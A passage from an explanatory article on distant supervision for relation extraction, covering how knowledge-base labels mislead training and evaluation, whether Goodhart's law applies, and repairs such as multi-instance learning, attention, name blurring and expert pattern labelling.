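|---|---|---|
| RESIDE | 33.4 | 35.8 |
| RL-DSRE | 32.6 | 55.1 |
| PCNN | 32.2 | 56.8 |
| BGWA | 31.0 | 47.8 |
| BERT, trained on single sentences | about 50 | about 60 |

RESIDE was the best of the four older systems on Freebase labels and by far the worst on human labels. It led BGWA by 2.4 points on Freebase labels but trailed it by 12 points on human labels. PCNN scored below both RESIDE and RL-DSRE on Freebase labels but above both on human labels.

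Gao and colleagues suspect that RESIDE and BGWA suffered because both receive the entities' types as extra input, which makes the type shortcut easier to learn. This is plausible, but they did not retrain either system without the types.

The two columns also come from different collections of sentences. Only 32% of the sentences in the human-labelled test express none of the relations, while the Freebase-labelled test consists almost entirely of "no relation" sentences. This difference helps explain why every system scored higher on the human labels, and it may have affected some systems more than others.

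For BERT and PCNN, Gao and colleagues removed this difference by scoring both systems on the same sentences with each set of labels. Among the most confident predictions, BERT was well ahead with Freebase's labels, but PCNN was well ahead with the human labels. Only the labels had changed, so they must account for the reversal. BERT still had the higher AUC over the whole list of predictions, so a researcher who wanted as many facts as possible would choose it, but one who planned to use only the most confident predictions might do better with PCNN.

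The choice of relations gave extractors another way to score well without using much of what a sentence says. The original NYT10 had 12 relations for regional capitals, including one for the capitals of US states. The cleaned dataset merged them, which should have made the task easier, but PCNN's AUC on Freebase labels fell slightly, from 33.6 to 32.2. Gao and colleagues suggest that the old list let a network predict "capital of a US state" whenever the first entity was a US state. The cleaned dataset also has about a fifth fewer training sentences, which could explain some of the drop.

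### Schnitzler and Vienna

Gao and colleagues found that most of BERT's confident mistakes were predictions of facts that Freebase lists but the text doesn't support. For example, one sentence says that Arthur Schnitzler wrote a story set in Vienna, and BERT predicted that Vienna was his place of birth. Schnitzler was indeed born there, so the prediction is correct under the held-out test, but it is wrong under the annotators' labels because a story's setting doesn't show where its author was born.

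The way the researchers chose the "no relation" sentences can't explain these mistakes. It could have made BERT look worse in general, since a BERT model chose sentences it flagged as suspicious, and some of those would be its own false alarms. But sentences about facts that Freebase lists have positive labels, and the annotators read all the sentences with positive labels.

Either stored knowledge or a pattern learned from the labels could explain BERT's answer about Schnitzler, as with LLaMA's prediction about Arne Duncan. Either way, BERT would need the names or what they reveal about the entities.

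To test this, Gao and colleagues trained and tested a version of BERT with the names hidden. Its most confident predictions were more precise than those of ordinary BERT, which suggests that the names caused some of ordinary BERT's false positives. Further down the ranking, ordinary BERT did better because it could use the names to find more facts. Hiding a name removes both the stored knowledge and the learned shortcut, so the experiment can't show which was responsible.

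The human labels also changed the assessment of bag-level training, a standard remedy for false positive labels. In this method, a network learns from all the sentences about a pair together, so it can give less weight to those that don't fit the label. This raised PCNN's AUC on human labels from about 50 to as much as 56.8. It lowered BERT's from about 60 to between 51.2 and 58.1, depending on how the network combined the sentences.

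The held-out test also showed that bag-level training hurt BERT, but it greatly exaggerated the loss in one setting. When the network used only the highest-scoring sentence in each bag, BERT lost about 12 points on Freebase labels and about two on human labels. The reason for the loss isn't clear. Gao and colleagues suggest that BERT can already pick out useful patterns from noisy data, and that training on whole bags makes a large network harder to optimise. They also had to limit BERT to four sentences per bag during training to save memory. A trial with PCNN suggested that sampling sentences did little harm, but they did not repeat the trial with BERT.

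### What researchers test on now

Recent papers use both kinds of test, sometimes together. Mariotti, Guidetti and Mandreoli (2025) tested a new extractor, SCoRE, on five datasets. Two, the original NYT10 and the Wikidata-based DisRex, have automatic test labels. The other three, including Gao and colleagues' NYT10m, have human labels. On the original NYT10, SCoRE beat an older system, PARE, by 2.8 points of F1 (89.2 to 86.4). On NYT10m it led by only 0.1 (77.6 to 77.5). The two versions also have different relations and training sentences, so the labels may not be the only reason the lead shrank.

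Human labels don't help much if the test leaves out the sentences where they matter most. Mariotti and colleagues removed every sentence labelled "no relation", reasoning that such sentences express nothing meaningful and could distort the scores. In NYT10m this removes about a third of the test, including any sentence about a listed fact in which the annotators found no relation at all. Such a test doesn't penalize a system for predicting Schnitzler's birthplace from the setting of his story.

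In *Combining Distantly Supervised Models with In Context Learning*, Rathore, Faisal and colleagues (2025) kept only a few of these sentences. They tested on 538 sentences from NYT10m, chosen to cover the relations more evenly, and only 30 of the 722 labels are "no relation". PARE scored 42 on this sample, far below the 77.5 that Mariotti and colleagues reported from the same source. The more even coverage probably explains much of the gap, because four common relations make up 80% of the full test and most systems handle them about equally well. An F1 score on NYT10m therefore means little unless the paper specifies which sentences it used.

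In the same test, GPT-4o scored 56 with only a list of relations and no training examples, well ahead of the systems trained on Freebase labels. A held-out test might have hidden this advantage, because GPT-4o had not trained on the labels and so could not have learned their errors. GPT-4o's score rose to 63 when Rathore and colleagues added examples that PARE had helped to select from the automatically labelled data.

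In Wiki20m, another common test with human labels, the "no relation" sentences come from entity pairs that do have a relation in Wikidata, but one that isn't on the dataset's list. So a high score shows that an extractor can tell relations apart, but not that it can recognise a sentence that states no relation.

The Hebrew dataset from Keinan and colleagues comes closer to testing this directly. It has two human-labelled sets of 500 examples. Each example pairs a passage with a fact that Wikidata lists about two entities in the passage. The passage expressed the fact in 61.4% of the examples in one set and 52.0% in the other, so a program that accepted every listed fact would be wrong about nearly half of the second set.

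Some researchers still rely on automatic test labels. Arzt and colleagues used them for two of their three datasets, although comparing the datasets was part of their purpose. *Re-Representation in Sentential Relation Extraction with Sequence Routing Algorithm* (2025) describes a model that scored below the best systems on Wikidata labels, and attributes a significant portion of the model's apparent errors to confusion in the labels. This may well be true, but checking only the cases where a model disagrees with the labels won't reveal the cases where both are wrong.

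Tests on whole documents usually use either DocRED or its more complete revision, Re-DocRED. In *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, Lu, Zhu and Li (2026) tested how much this choice matters by scoring the same predictions with both sets of labels. They compared two extractors, one based on ATLOP and one called P3M, on 498 documents. For each, they measured how much better it did on relations within a sentence than on relations spanning several sentences. Researchers often present a smaller gap as a sign that a system is better at combining information across a document.

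With DocRED's labels, P3M's gap was 0.031 smaller than the other extractor's, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero. With Re-DocRED's labels, P3M's gap was 0.005 larger, too small a difference to distinguish from a tie. Lu and colleagues call the result exploratory, and they retrained both extractors instead of using the published versions, which had scored below their reported results. But each extractor's predictions were the same in both tests, so P3M's apparent advantage depended on which relations the labels had left out.

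## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law describes part of this case. It may explain why an extractor that matches a knowledge base more closely can get worse at identifying what sentences say, although the evidence for this is limited. The law can't explain the errors in the labels, because the labels would not match the sentences even if nobody trained a classifier on them.

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) credits the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern with the best-known version, which is that a measure stops being a good one once people turn it into a target. If a government judges schools by test scores, for example, teachers may drill pupils for the test, and scores can rise without any improvement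 in education.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In distant supervision, the goal is to recognise what a sentence expresses (S), and the proxy is what the knowledge base lists (K). Training optimises the proxy by adjusting a classifier to agree with K as often as possible. Researchers also optimise it by keeping the classifiers with the best held-out scores, which depend on K too. According to *Manual Evaluation Matters*, NYT10 came without a public validation set, and some researchers tuned their systems directly on the test set.

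### Four ways for a proxy to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial Goodhart effects.

In the regressional case, the proxy equals the goal plus random error, so choosing the highest proxy score tends to select a large error too. This happens with every imperfect measure, including K. The extractor with the best held-out score probably owes some of its lead to matching Freebase's mistakes. But random error usually makes the winner worse than its score suggested, not the worst of the group. RESIDE led the older systems in Gao and colleagues' held-out test but came last on human labels, which suggests a more systematic problem.

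An extremal effect occurs when optimisation pushes the proxy into a range where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In principle, this case fits that description well. A classifier can improve its match with K up to a point by learning phrases that state the relation, but to match K perfectly it would have to memorise the list of pairs, which doesn't require reading the sentences.

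The causal variety of Goodhart's law requires an intervention that changes how the proxy relates to the goal. It doesn't fit here, because ordinary training changes neither the knowledge base nor the sentences. Manheim and Garrabrant also discuss the related mistake of overlooking a shared cause, which here is the truth of the fact. Among pairs that are related, K may therefore be little help in identifying which sentences state the relation.

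A causal effect could arise if people added an extractor's output to a knowledge base and then used that knowledge base to label new training data. The extractor's mistakes would become labels, and agreement with the labels would rise without any improvement in reading. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, discuss this kind of feedback as "performativity", but leave it out of their main argument because they consider the research too preliminary. This feedback can't affect Freebase, which no longer changes, but it could affect Wikidata.

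The adversarial variety of Goodhart's law needs someone with other aims who exploits the proxy. Newspaper reporters and Freebase's editors were not trying to fool an extractor. Researchers who want to publish do have a reason to raise their held-out scores. This resembles what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story about people in colonial India who bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. But tuning on a test set doesn't show that anyone meant to exploit Freebase's errors.

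### The objection that nobody games a fixed label

The main objection to applying Goodhart's law here is that training leaves the labels unchanged. If 31% of the positive labels are wrong before training, 31% are still wrong afterwards. The relationship between K and S across the sentences hasn't collapsed, so it may be simpler to call this label noise or poor measurement.

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the fullest account of the measurement view. They separate a construct, which is what someone wants to measure, from its operationalisation, the procedure that produces the number. In one of their examples, US healthcare providers choose patients for extra care using models that treat the cost of a patient's care as a measure of need. This choice of measure was the problem, because Black patients often had less access to care and so cost less than white patients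 with the same needs. In one model that other researchers examined, only 18% of the selected patients were Black.

For distant supervision, the construct is what the sentence expresses and the operationalisation is a database lookup. The lookup is very reliable in Jacobs and Wallach's sense, because repeating it gives the same answer. Its validity, meaning whether it measures the right thing, is much weaker. They divide validity into seven aspects, and K has trouble with several:

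- **Content validity** requires a measure to draw on the properties that matter to the construct. K is assigned without using the sentence, apart from the two names.
- **Discriminant validity** is weak if a measure picks up some other construct. Dumitrache and colleagues found a strong link between living in a place and dying there in the automatic labels, but not in what crowd workers read in the sentences.
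- **Convergent validity** means agreement with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with a poorly validated measure can give a "false sense of security". Their example is a score for the risk of reoffending that relies on arrest records and would probably agree with other scores that do the same. Held-out evaluation has this weakness, since the training and test labels come from the same lookup.

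On the measurement view, "noise" can also be a misleading word for errors in knowledge-base labels, because many of them are systematic. Jacobs and Wallach point out that repeated measurements with an unbiased ruler average out to a person's true height, but heights on dating websites don't, because people overstate them, men more than women. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies the same framework to language models used as judges, calls the first kind of error random and the second systematic.

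Problems of measurement validity and Goodhart's law can overlap, though. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) treats proxies as a special case of measurement models. Consequential validity, one of Jacobs and Wallach's seven aspects, covers what happens when people use a measure, including teaching to the test. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* proposes "proxy failure" as a single mechanism behind Goodhart's law and similar effects. *Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024) argues that proxy failure contributes to bad measurement. The important question here is whether optimisation adds to the errors already in the labels.

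### Errors that training selects for

Training selects among classifiers, not sentences, and each classifier has two scores: how often it agrees with K and how often it is right about S. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's model covers this case, since its candidates can be the weights of a neural network. Even with fixed labels, among the classifiers that agree best with K, closer agreement with K may no longer go with greater accuracy about S.

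Whether training favours classifiers that reproduce label errors depends on the kind of error. If every label has the same chance of being flipped, and that chance is below one half, the classifier that agrees most with the labels is also the one that most accurately identifies what the sentences say. These errors exist before training, but with enough data, training doesn't favour classifiers that reproduce them.

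Errors that follow the wording are different. In the earlier invented example, 25% of the "director at" sentences and 20% of the "launched" sentences have positive labels, although only "launched" states founding. With 2,000 sentences for each phrase, five possible classifiers would score as follows:

| Classifier | Agrees with the labels | Right about the sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts both phrases | 22.5% | 50% |
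| Accepts only "launched" | 47.5% | 100% |
| Accepts only "director at" | 52.5% | 0% |
| Rejects both phrases | 77.5% | 50% |
| Looks up the names in a list of known founders | 100% | 47.5% |

Three worse classifiers agree with the labels more often than the perfect reader (second row) does. Training that started from the perfect reader would therefore move away from it. The labels contained mistakes from the beginning, but optimisation creates the preference for a classifier that repeats them.

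This example illustrates a general limit. If a share d of the labels is wrong and a classifier disagrees with a share e of the labels, it must be wrong about at least d − e of the sentences. A perfect reader disagrees with exactly the wrong labels, so its e equals d. Any classifier with e below d must therefore misread some sentences. When label errors are random, a classifier can get e below d only by memorising its training labels, which doesn't help on new sentences. When the errors follow a pattern, it can also get e below d on new sentences labelled from the same knowledge base, and its held-out score will improve.

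### When does a better proxy score stop helping?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang model Goodhart's law by writing the proxy as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. They then calculate whether M still correlates with G among the candidates with the highest M. In the weak form of the law, the correlation falls to zero and pushing M higher becomes useless. In the strong form, it turns negative and pushing M higher does harm.

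The result depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how often very large values occur. These are three of the cases they worked out:

| Goal | Discrepancy | What happens to the goal as selection on M gets stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | It keeps improving, although the correlation slowly approaches zero |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Exponential | It improves and then levels off |
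| Uniform between 0 and 1 | Power law, with a much heavier tail | It improves, then falls back to the average for unselected candidates |

When the discrepancy has a heavy tail, a candidate with an extremely high M most likely has a huge discrepancy rather than an excellent G. A high correlation between M and G over all candidates offers limited protection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that with such a discrepancy, even a proxy with a 0.99 correlation to the goal may become counterproductive for selecting less than the top 14% of candidates.

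These cases assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* points out that selecting on the proxy is then never worse on average than choosing at random. El-Mhamdi and Hoang showed that when the discrepancy depends on the goal, the goal can get worse without limit.

For extractors, M can be the share of sentences on which a classifier matches K, and G the share on which it matches S. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the discrepancy has no heavy tail. But it can't be independent of the goal, because a perfect reader has a discrepancy of −d and a classifier that matches every label has a discrepancy of +d. If it were independent, the classifiers with the highest M would be excellent readers. No classifier can have both the best possible reading and the largest discrepancy, so this dependence matters more here than the tail.

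*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the independence assumption and finds that coupling between the goal and the discrepancy doesn't change the type of Goodhart effect when both have light tails. This offers limited reassurance about extractors, because normal distributions, the standard light-tailed case, have no upper limit, while a classifier can't agree with more than 100% of the labels. The conflict between K and S is sharpest near that limit.

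It is also unclear how well these results describe training, which adjusts one network step by step instead of picking the best from a random collection. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* makes this caveat about its own model. Maier and colleagues nevertheless argue that the strong form is plausibly the default under heavy optimisation, because a real discrepancy is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a better outcome. They are writing about general-purpose AI, where nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, but researchers can use human labels to look for it in an extractor.

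*Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical critique by Neth, examines a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the goal depends on many features, the proxy covers only some of them, and resources are limited, so maximising the proxy eventually drives every neglected feature to its lowest possible value. Neth accepts this result but rejects the model's condition for when it does harm, partly because the condition excludes any goal with a lower limit. Accuracy can't fall below zero, so the condition could never hold for an extractor, even a very inaccurate one.

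Neth's own condition is that some neglected feature starts above its minimum, and that reducing it to the minimum would leave things worse than they were at the start. A rough equivalent would be an extractor that starts out using the wording and ends up using only the names. It is rough because K is correlated with S rather than being a component of it, and because Neth's results describe the long run, whereas training stops at some point.

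Neth also distinguishes loss relative to the best possible outcome from loss relative to the starting point. An extractor trained on K can be much worse than one trained on accurate labels and still be better than it was before training. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) contains a related result for agents that act in the world: an imperfect proxy can improve on the status quo if the agent's capabilities are limited enough, but a sufficiently capable agent pursuing the same proxy causes a catastrophe. A mislabelled birthplace is far less serious, but capability may matter in a similar way for extractors, since a large network can memorise names that a simple phrase-based classifier can't use.

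### Does reading get worse as the fit improves?

If K is only a poor measure, better labels should produce a better extractor, but a closer fit to K needn't make an extractor read sentences less accurately. The strong form of Goodhart's law predicts that beyond some point it will. The fit has to be measured on new pairs, because a network that memorises its training labels may also read less accurately through ordinary overfitting. Overfitting should lower both the score against K on new pairs and the score on human labels, whereas under the strong form the score against K keeps rising while the score on human labels falls.

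The widest comparison comes from Gao and colleagues, who scored many extractors on both kinds of labels. The table shows AUC as a percentage.

| Extractors | Freebase labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| CNN and PCNN, trained on single sentences | 20 to 21 | 49 to 51 |
| PCNN, trained on bags | 28 to 32 | 53 to 57 |
| BERT, trained on bags without attention | 39 to 43 | 57 to 58 |
| BERT, trained on single sentences | about 50 | about 60 |

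Except for RESIDE and BGWA, held-out scores and scores on human labels rise together, which counts against a strong general Goodhart effect in this range. Someone choosing among the four older systems by held-out score would have picked RESIDE, which scored 35.8 on human labels, when the average of the four was 48.9. With BERT on the list, the same rule would have picked BERT, which was also best on human labels. But these are different networks, not one network fitted more and more closely to K, and the two tests use different sentences. When Gao and colleagues used the same sentences for both tests, the ranking of BERT and PCNN on their most confident predictions reversed from one test to the other.

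A held-out test can also be inaccurate without leading researchers to choose the wrong system. *Active Testing* (2020) reports that one network's held-out precision-recall curve was 0.55 away from the curve based on human judgments. The distance was 0.15 for a method that corrects the held-out test with a small number of human labels. But the held-out test would still rank systems correctly if it underrated them all by the same amount.

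In one of two studies that followed a single model through training, Arzt and colleagues found that training LLaMA on the New York Times data lowered its score on the human-labelled TACRED-RE, although the model then matched Freebase's labels closely. This result comes closest to the strong form of Goodhart's law, but some of the drop may come from learning another dataset's conventions.

Sun's experiment looks more like the weak form, because the gain from training Qwen3-8B on DocRED's incomplete labels disappeared under the more complete ones.

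Neither study shows whether reading first improved and then declined, because the published results compare a model only before and after training. Researchers could find out by saving copies of an extractor during training and scoring each one on the same sentences against both Freebase's labels and human labels, which Gao and colleagues' test set already includes.

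## Which repairs recover what the sentence says?

Most repairs for distant supervision either change the assumptions about the labels used in training or limit what the extractor can learn from names. Their overall gains are usually a few points. Some of the larger gains came from asking people to judge a modest number of phrases or sentences, partly because it's impossible to tell from labels copied from a knowledge base which ones are wrong about the text.

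### Requiring only one sentence per bag

Riedel and colleagues stopped assuming that every sentence about a listed pair expresses the relation and assumed only that at least one does. Their approach is a form of multi-instance learning, which researchers first used in the 1990s to predict drug activity. The learner gets labels for bags of examples instead of single examples, and a positive label means only that at least one example in the bag is positive.

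For each pair of entities, the model has one variable for their relation, such as "founded" or "no relation", and an on-off variable for each sentence that mentions the pair. A sentence is "on" if the model treats it as expressing the relation, and only those sentences contribute evidence about the pair. Freebase supplies the relation during training, but the model must infer which sentences are on.

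As in the baseline, the training program compares two possible answers at a time and adjusts the weights when the model prefers the worse one. Here an answer is an arrangement of all these variables. It gains a point if its relation matches Freebase and loses a point if it doesn't. The sentences affect the score as follows:

- If Freebase lists a relation for the pair, the arrangement gains one point if at least one sentence is on and loses one if none is.
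- If Freebase lists no relation, the arrangement loses one point for every sentence that is on.

For McNamee and Elevation Partners, turning on only the "founded by" sentence gives as many points as turning on both, so the program no longer has to treat "a managing director at" as evidence of founding. The phrase can also lose weight elsewhere, because turning on a sentence about a director whom Freebase doesn't list as a founder lowers the score by a point.

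People judged the top 1,000 predictions, and precision was 91%, compared with 87% for the baseline. For "founded", precision in the top 100 rose from 45% to 72%. Riedel and colleagues also tested a model that had the same variables but rewarded every active sentence about a listed pair. It did worse than the baseline on the predictions that people judged, which suggests that the gain came from the weaker assumption, not the extra variables.

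The weaker assumption makes no difference when a pair has only one sentence. If a newspaper mentions a founder and a company together once, in a sentence that calls the founder a director, "at least one sentence" has to mean that one. Riedel and colleagues attributed some of their model's remaining "director of" mistakes to this. Such pairs are common. *Multi-instance Multi-label Learning for Relation Extraction* (Surdeanu, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2012) reports that only 46.4% of the listed pairs in this training data have more than one sentence.

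Larger bags can break the assumption too, since NYT-H annotators often found no sentence in a bag that expressed the listed relation. In those cases, training rewards the model for marking a sentence as expressing the relation when it doesn't.

### Allowing several relations for one pair

Riedel and colleagues' model allows only one relation per pair of entities, so it can't record that Steve Jobs both founded Apple and ran it. Hoffmann and colleagues removed this limit in 2011 with a system called MultiR. It gives each sentence one label, either a relation or "none", and assigns the pair every relation given to at least one of its sentences.

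During training, MultiR first labels the sentences about a pair without using Freebase. If the resulting relations don't match Freebase's list, it searches for the best-scoring sentence labels that would produce that list. It then raises the weights of features that support the new labels and lowers the weights of those that support the original ones. For Jobs and Apple, at least one sentence must be labeled as expressing the founding and another as expressing his job as chief executive, but the scores determine which ones.

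Hoffmann and colleagues tested MultiR on a sample of 1,000 sentences that they labelled by hand. It had a precision of 72.4% and a recall of 51.9%, for an F1 of 60.5%. The true recall may be lower, because the sample included only sentences that matched a Freebase fact or in which a system had found a relation. When they trained MultiR with a separate example for each listed relation, so that a pair's labels could conflict, F1 fell to 40.3%.

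MultiR's answers were sometimes much more accurate than its training labels. Only 12% of the sentences matched to a birthplace fact gave a birthplace, but every birthplace the researchers checked in MultiR's output was correct. However, MultiR found only a third of the birthplaces in the matched sentences, a figure based on about a dozen true examples. For company founders, its precision was 71% and its recall was 11%. It found no examples of "administrative divisions", and almost none of the sentences matched to that relation expressed it.

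MultiR uses a fixed rule to combine sentences. Surdeanu and colleagues replaced that rule with a trained classifier for each relation. These classifiers use the labels on all the sentences about a pair of entities, so they can learn that some relations exclude each other. A version without this ability predicted both that Mexico City is part of Mexico and that Mexico City contains Mexico. The full system dropped the second prediction.

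Training alternates between assigning each sentence its most likely label, given the current classifiers and the relations listed for the pair, and retraining the classifiers on those labels. It begins with ordinary distant supervision labels, so the first classifiers learn from the errors that the method is supposed to remove.

The classifiers for pairs also learn which relations tend to occur together in the knowledge base. For example, the system learned a positive link between living in a place and being born there. This helps it predict what Freebase lists, but could lead it to add a birthplace when the text gives only a residence.

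The new system improved only slightly on Surdeanu and colleagues' simpler baseline, which classified each sentence separately and gave a pair every relation found in any of its sentences. Its best F1 was just over one point higher on the New York Times data and three points higher on a second collection, for which experts had compiled the correct answers. Among the roughly 2% of New York Times test pairs with at least ten sentences, the new system raised precision from 43.8% to 64.8%, while recall fell from 36.8% to 31.6%.

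Neither test checked what individual sentences say. The New York Times test used Freebase, and the scoring program for the other collection accepted a correct fact regardless of which document supported it.

Adilova, Giesselbach and Rüping (2018), in *Making Efficient Use of a Domain Expert's Time in Relation Extraction*, tested multi-instance learning on hand-labelled sentences. They trained a convolutional network on New York Times sentences, with labels from Wikidata and another knowledge base. Choosing only the highest-scoring sentence from each bag raised F1 from 43.8% to 45.4%. The same network scored 61.3% after training on 17,638 hand-labelled sentences. Those sentences came from the same collection as the test sentences, so better labels may not explain the whole gap.

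### Allowing facts to be missing

MultiR assumes that the text states every fact in the database and that any fact missing from the database is also missing from the text. In 2013, Ritter and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. Their model uses separate variables for the database and the text and allows the two to disagree, with a penalty.

Ritter and colleagues' model applies one penalty when the database lists a fact that no sentence expresses, and another when a sentence expresses a fact that the database lacks. If both penalties are infinite, the model works like MultiR. With smaller penalties, it can leave every sentence about a listed pair unmarked, or find a relation for an unlisted pair. The penalty for a fact missing from the database also depends on how well known the entities are, since databases have more gaps for obscure ones.

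On average, this raised the area under the precision-recall curve by 27% compared with models that did not allow for missing facts. But the right penalties depend on how often each kind of disagreement occurs, which can't be determined from the labels. Positive-unlabelled learning has the same problem because it needs an estimate of how many unlisted pairs are related.

### Giving sentences different weights

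Neural networks allowed a less rigid choice among the sentences in a bag. In 2016, Yankai Lin and colleagues used attention, in which a network learns how much weight to give each sentence. *Combining Distant and Direct Supervision for Neural Relation Extraction* (Beltagy, Lo and Ammar, 2018) compares several versions of this method.

The network turns each sentence j into a list of numbers, sⱼ, and calculates a score uⱼ for it. The usual formula for the sentence's weight is

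wⱼ = exp(uⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(uᵢ),

where the sum covers all the sentences in the bag. The network then predicts the relation from the weighted average, Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ. These weights always add up to 1, so some sentence has to count even if none expresses the relation. A bag with one sentence gives it a weight of 1, whatever it says.

In Beltagy and colleagues' tests against Freebase, attention raised the AUC from 0.244 to 0.272 when the network averaged the sentences. (They measured only the part of the curve with recall below 0.4, so the maximum was 0.4.) When the network instead took the largest value at each position across the sentences, the AUC was 0.277 with equal weights and 0.278 with attention. This simpler way of combining sentences therefore provided the same benefit without attention.

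The benefit also depends on the network, since training on whole bags helped PCNN but hurt BERT in Gao and colleagues' tests.

### Limiting what the network gets from names

The repairs described so far change how sentences share a label. Another approach hides or blurs the names, on the assumption that an extractor with less information about them will rely more on the wording.

Hiding names completely also removes useful information. Mensah, Kochkina and colleagues (2025), in *A Variational Approach for Mitigating Entity Bias in Relation Extraction*, tried a compromise. Their network replaces the numbers that represent a name, x, with a blend

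x′ = (1 − β)x + βz,

where z is a random draw from a normal distribution. The network learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for this distribution, which can differ from name to name. In the main experiments β was 0.5, so half of the blend came from the original name.

Training adds a penalty for each number in z, equal to

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

The penalty is zero when μ is 0 and σ is 1, which makes z noise that contains no information about the name. The network can move away from these values if information about the name improves its predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

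Mensah and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training and with hiding the names. They tested each version on the original sentences and on copies with new names of the same type. The table shows F1 for LUKE on TACRED and on BioRED, a biomedical dataset.

| Version of LUKE | TACRED, original names | TACRED, new names | BioRED, original names | BioRED, new names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.1 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 51.8 |
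| Names hidden | 63.6 | 61.7 | 53.2 | 40.2 |
| Names blurred | 70.4 | 66.5 | 61.2 | 58.7 |

On TACRED, hiding the names lowered the score on the original sentences by 7.5 points and didn't raise it on the altered ones. Blurring the names lowered the score on the originals by less than a point and raised it on the altered sentences by almost three. On a financial dataset, ordinary LUKE lost only 1.6 points when the names changed, so there was less to repair, and blurring added about a point.

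When names are hidden from a network, changing them should have little effect on its score, but on BioRED the score fell 13 points. The altered sentences may differ from the originals in some other way, or the network may still have received some information about the names.

Because people labelled TACRED, these experiments measure how much a network relies on names but don't test whether it recovers from knowledge-base errors. Using the names lowers the training loss much more under distant supervision, so a network might still rely on them despite a larger penalty. Hiding the names also doesn't remove errors that correlate with the wording.

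### Asking people which phrases count

People can correct errors in wording directly. In *Knowledge Base Population using Semantic Label Propagation*, Sterckx, Demeester and colleagues (2015) asked an expert to label phrase patterns instead of sentences. Each pattern was the shortest grammatical path between two names, such as the one through "graduated from" that links a person to a university.

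They first trained an extractor on labels from Freebase. They then ranked the patterns by how much more often each appeared in positive examples than in negative ones, and gave the top ones to the expert. The expert spent five minutes on each relation, enough for 200 or more patterns, and accepted only those that were sufficient evidence of the relation. For city of birth, the expert accepted "born in" but not "mayor of" or "historian from".

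The researchers kept only the positive training examples that contained an accepted pattern. This excluded many unusual ways of stating a relation, so they then added examples with similar wording. They measured similarity by averaging the word embeddings along each path. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that tend to be close together for words with related meanings.

The table shows results, as percentages, on a US government test of how well a system finds facts about given people and organisations.

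| Training examples | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant supervision | 29.3 | 28.1 | 28.7 |
| Only those with accepted patterns | 35.5 | 33.7 | 34.7 |
| Accepted patterns and similar ones | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.4 |
| 50,000 hand-labelled examples | 22.7 | 26.0 | 24.3 |

Judging patterns for five minutes per relation takes less than three and a half hours for all 41 relations. Labelling 50,000 examples produced a worse extractor, even though it would take about 70 hours at the annotators' usual speed of five seconds per example. One likely reason is that a decision about a pattern applies to every example that contains it. For "founded by", the accepted patterns alone kept roughly 72,000 examples.

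Precision for "founded by" rose from 53.8% to 80.0% after filtering. This matches the problem with "director of", although the percentages could reflect only 7 correct answers out of 13 before filtering and 8 out of 10 afterwards. The filter also seems to have let some errors through, since it kept 22.7% of the "founded by" examples, while a manual check suggested that 13.3% of the original labels were right.

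The method can miss a good phrase if the knowledge base lists few of the pairs that the phrase links. For example, "launched" might rank too low for the expert to consider it. Filtering the positive examples also leaves the false negative labels in place.

Adilova and colleagues tried a similar repair with less success. They extracted the three-word phrases that most influenced their network and found many names among them, such as "brad pitt and" for the "spouse" relation. They removed training sentences containing phrases they considered meaningless or too specific, then retrained the network.

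F1 changed by more than a point for ten relations, rising for five and falling for five. The score for alternative names rose from 24.7% to 31.2%, and "real name was" became one of the influential phrases. The score for "founded by" fell from 19.3% to 13.3%. In some cases the network relied on other names instead, such as "vanessa gusmeroli of" for country of residence. Some of the original names appeared in both the training and test sentences, so removing a shortcut could lower the score even if the network relied more on the wording.

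### Adding sentences that people have read

Beltagy and colleagues used human labels to improve attention. They took about 34,000 labelled sentences from another project and reduced each label to whether the sentence expressed any of that project's relations. Their network learned to predict this label and used the prediction to weight each sentence in a bag. Because the labels recorded only whether a relation was present, the human-labelled data did not need to use the same relations as the knowledge base.

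They also changed the formula so that each sentence got its own weight between 0 and 1. The weights no longer had to add up to 1, so the network could give every sentence in a bag a low weight. This change didn't help without human labels, but with them it raised the AUC from 0.274 to 0.283, about 3%. Each figure is an average of three training runs, and results varied by about 0.004 to 0.007 between runs, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

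How the network used the labels also mattered. Adding the labelled sentences to the training data as single-sentence bags didn't consistently help, and with ordinary attention it lowered the AUC from 0.278 to 0.269. Beltagy and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences changed how common each relation was in training.

One example is a bag of three sentences about Fort Wadsworth, a site on Staten Island. The network trained without human labels gave 99% of the weight to an events listing that contained both names, and predicted "no relation". The network trained with human labels gave the three sentences similar weights and predicted the relation that Freebase lists.

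The test can't show whether this network was better at reading individual sentences, because Freebase supplied the correct answers. Beltagy and colleagues also attributed part of their baseline's lead over Lin's system to an extra input representing the two names. An entity shortcut could produce that kind of improvement on a test scored against Freebase.

### Training on the validation examples

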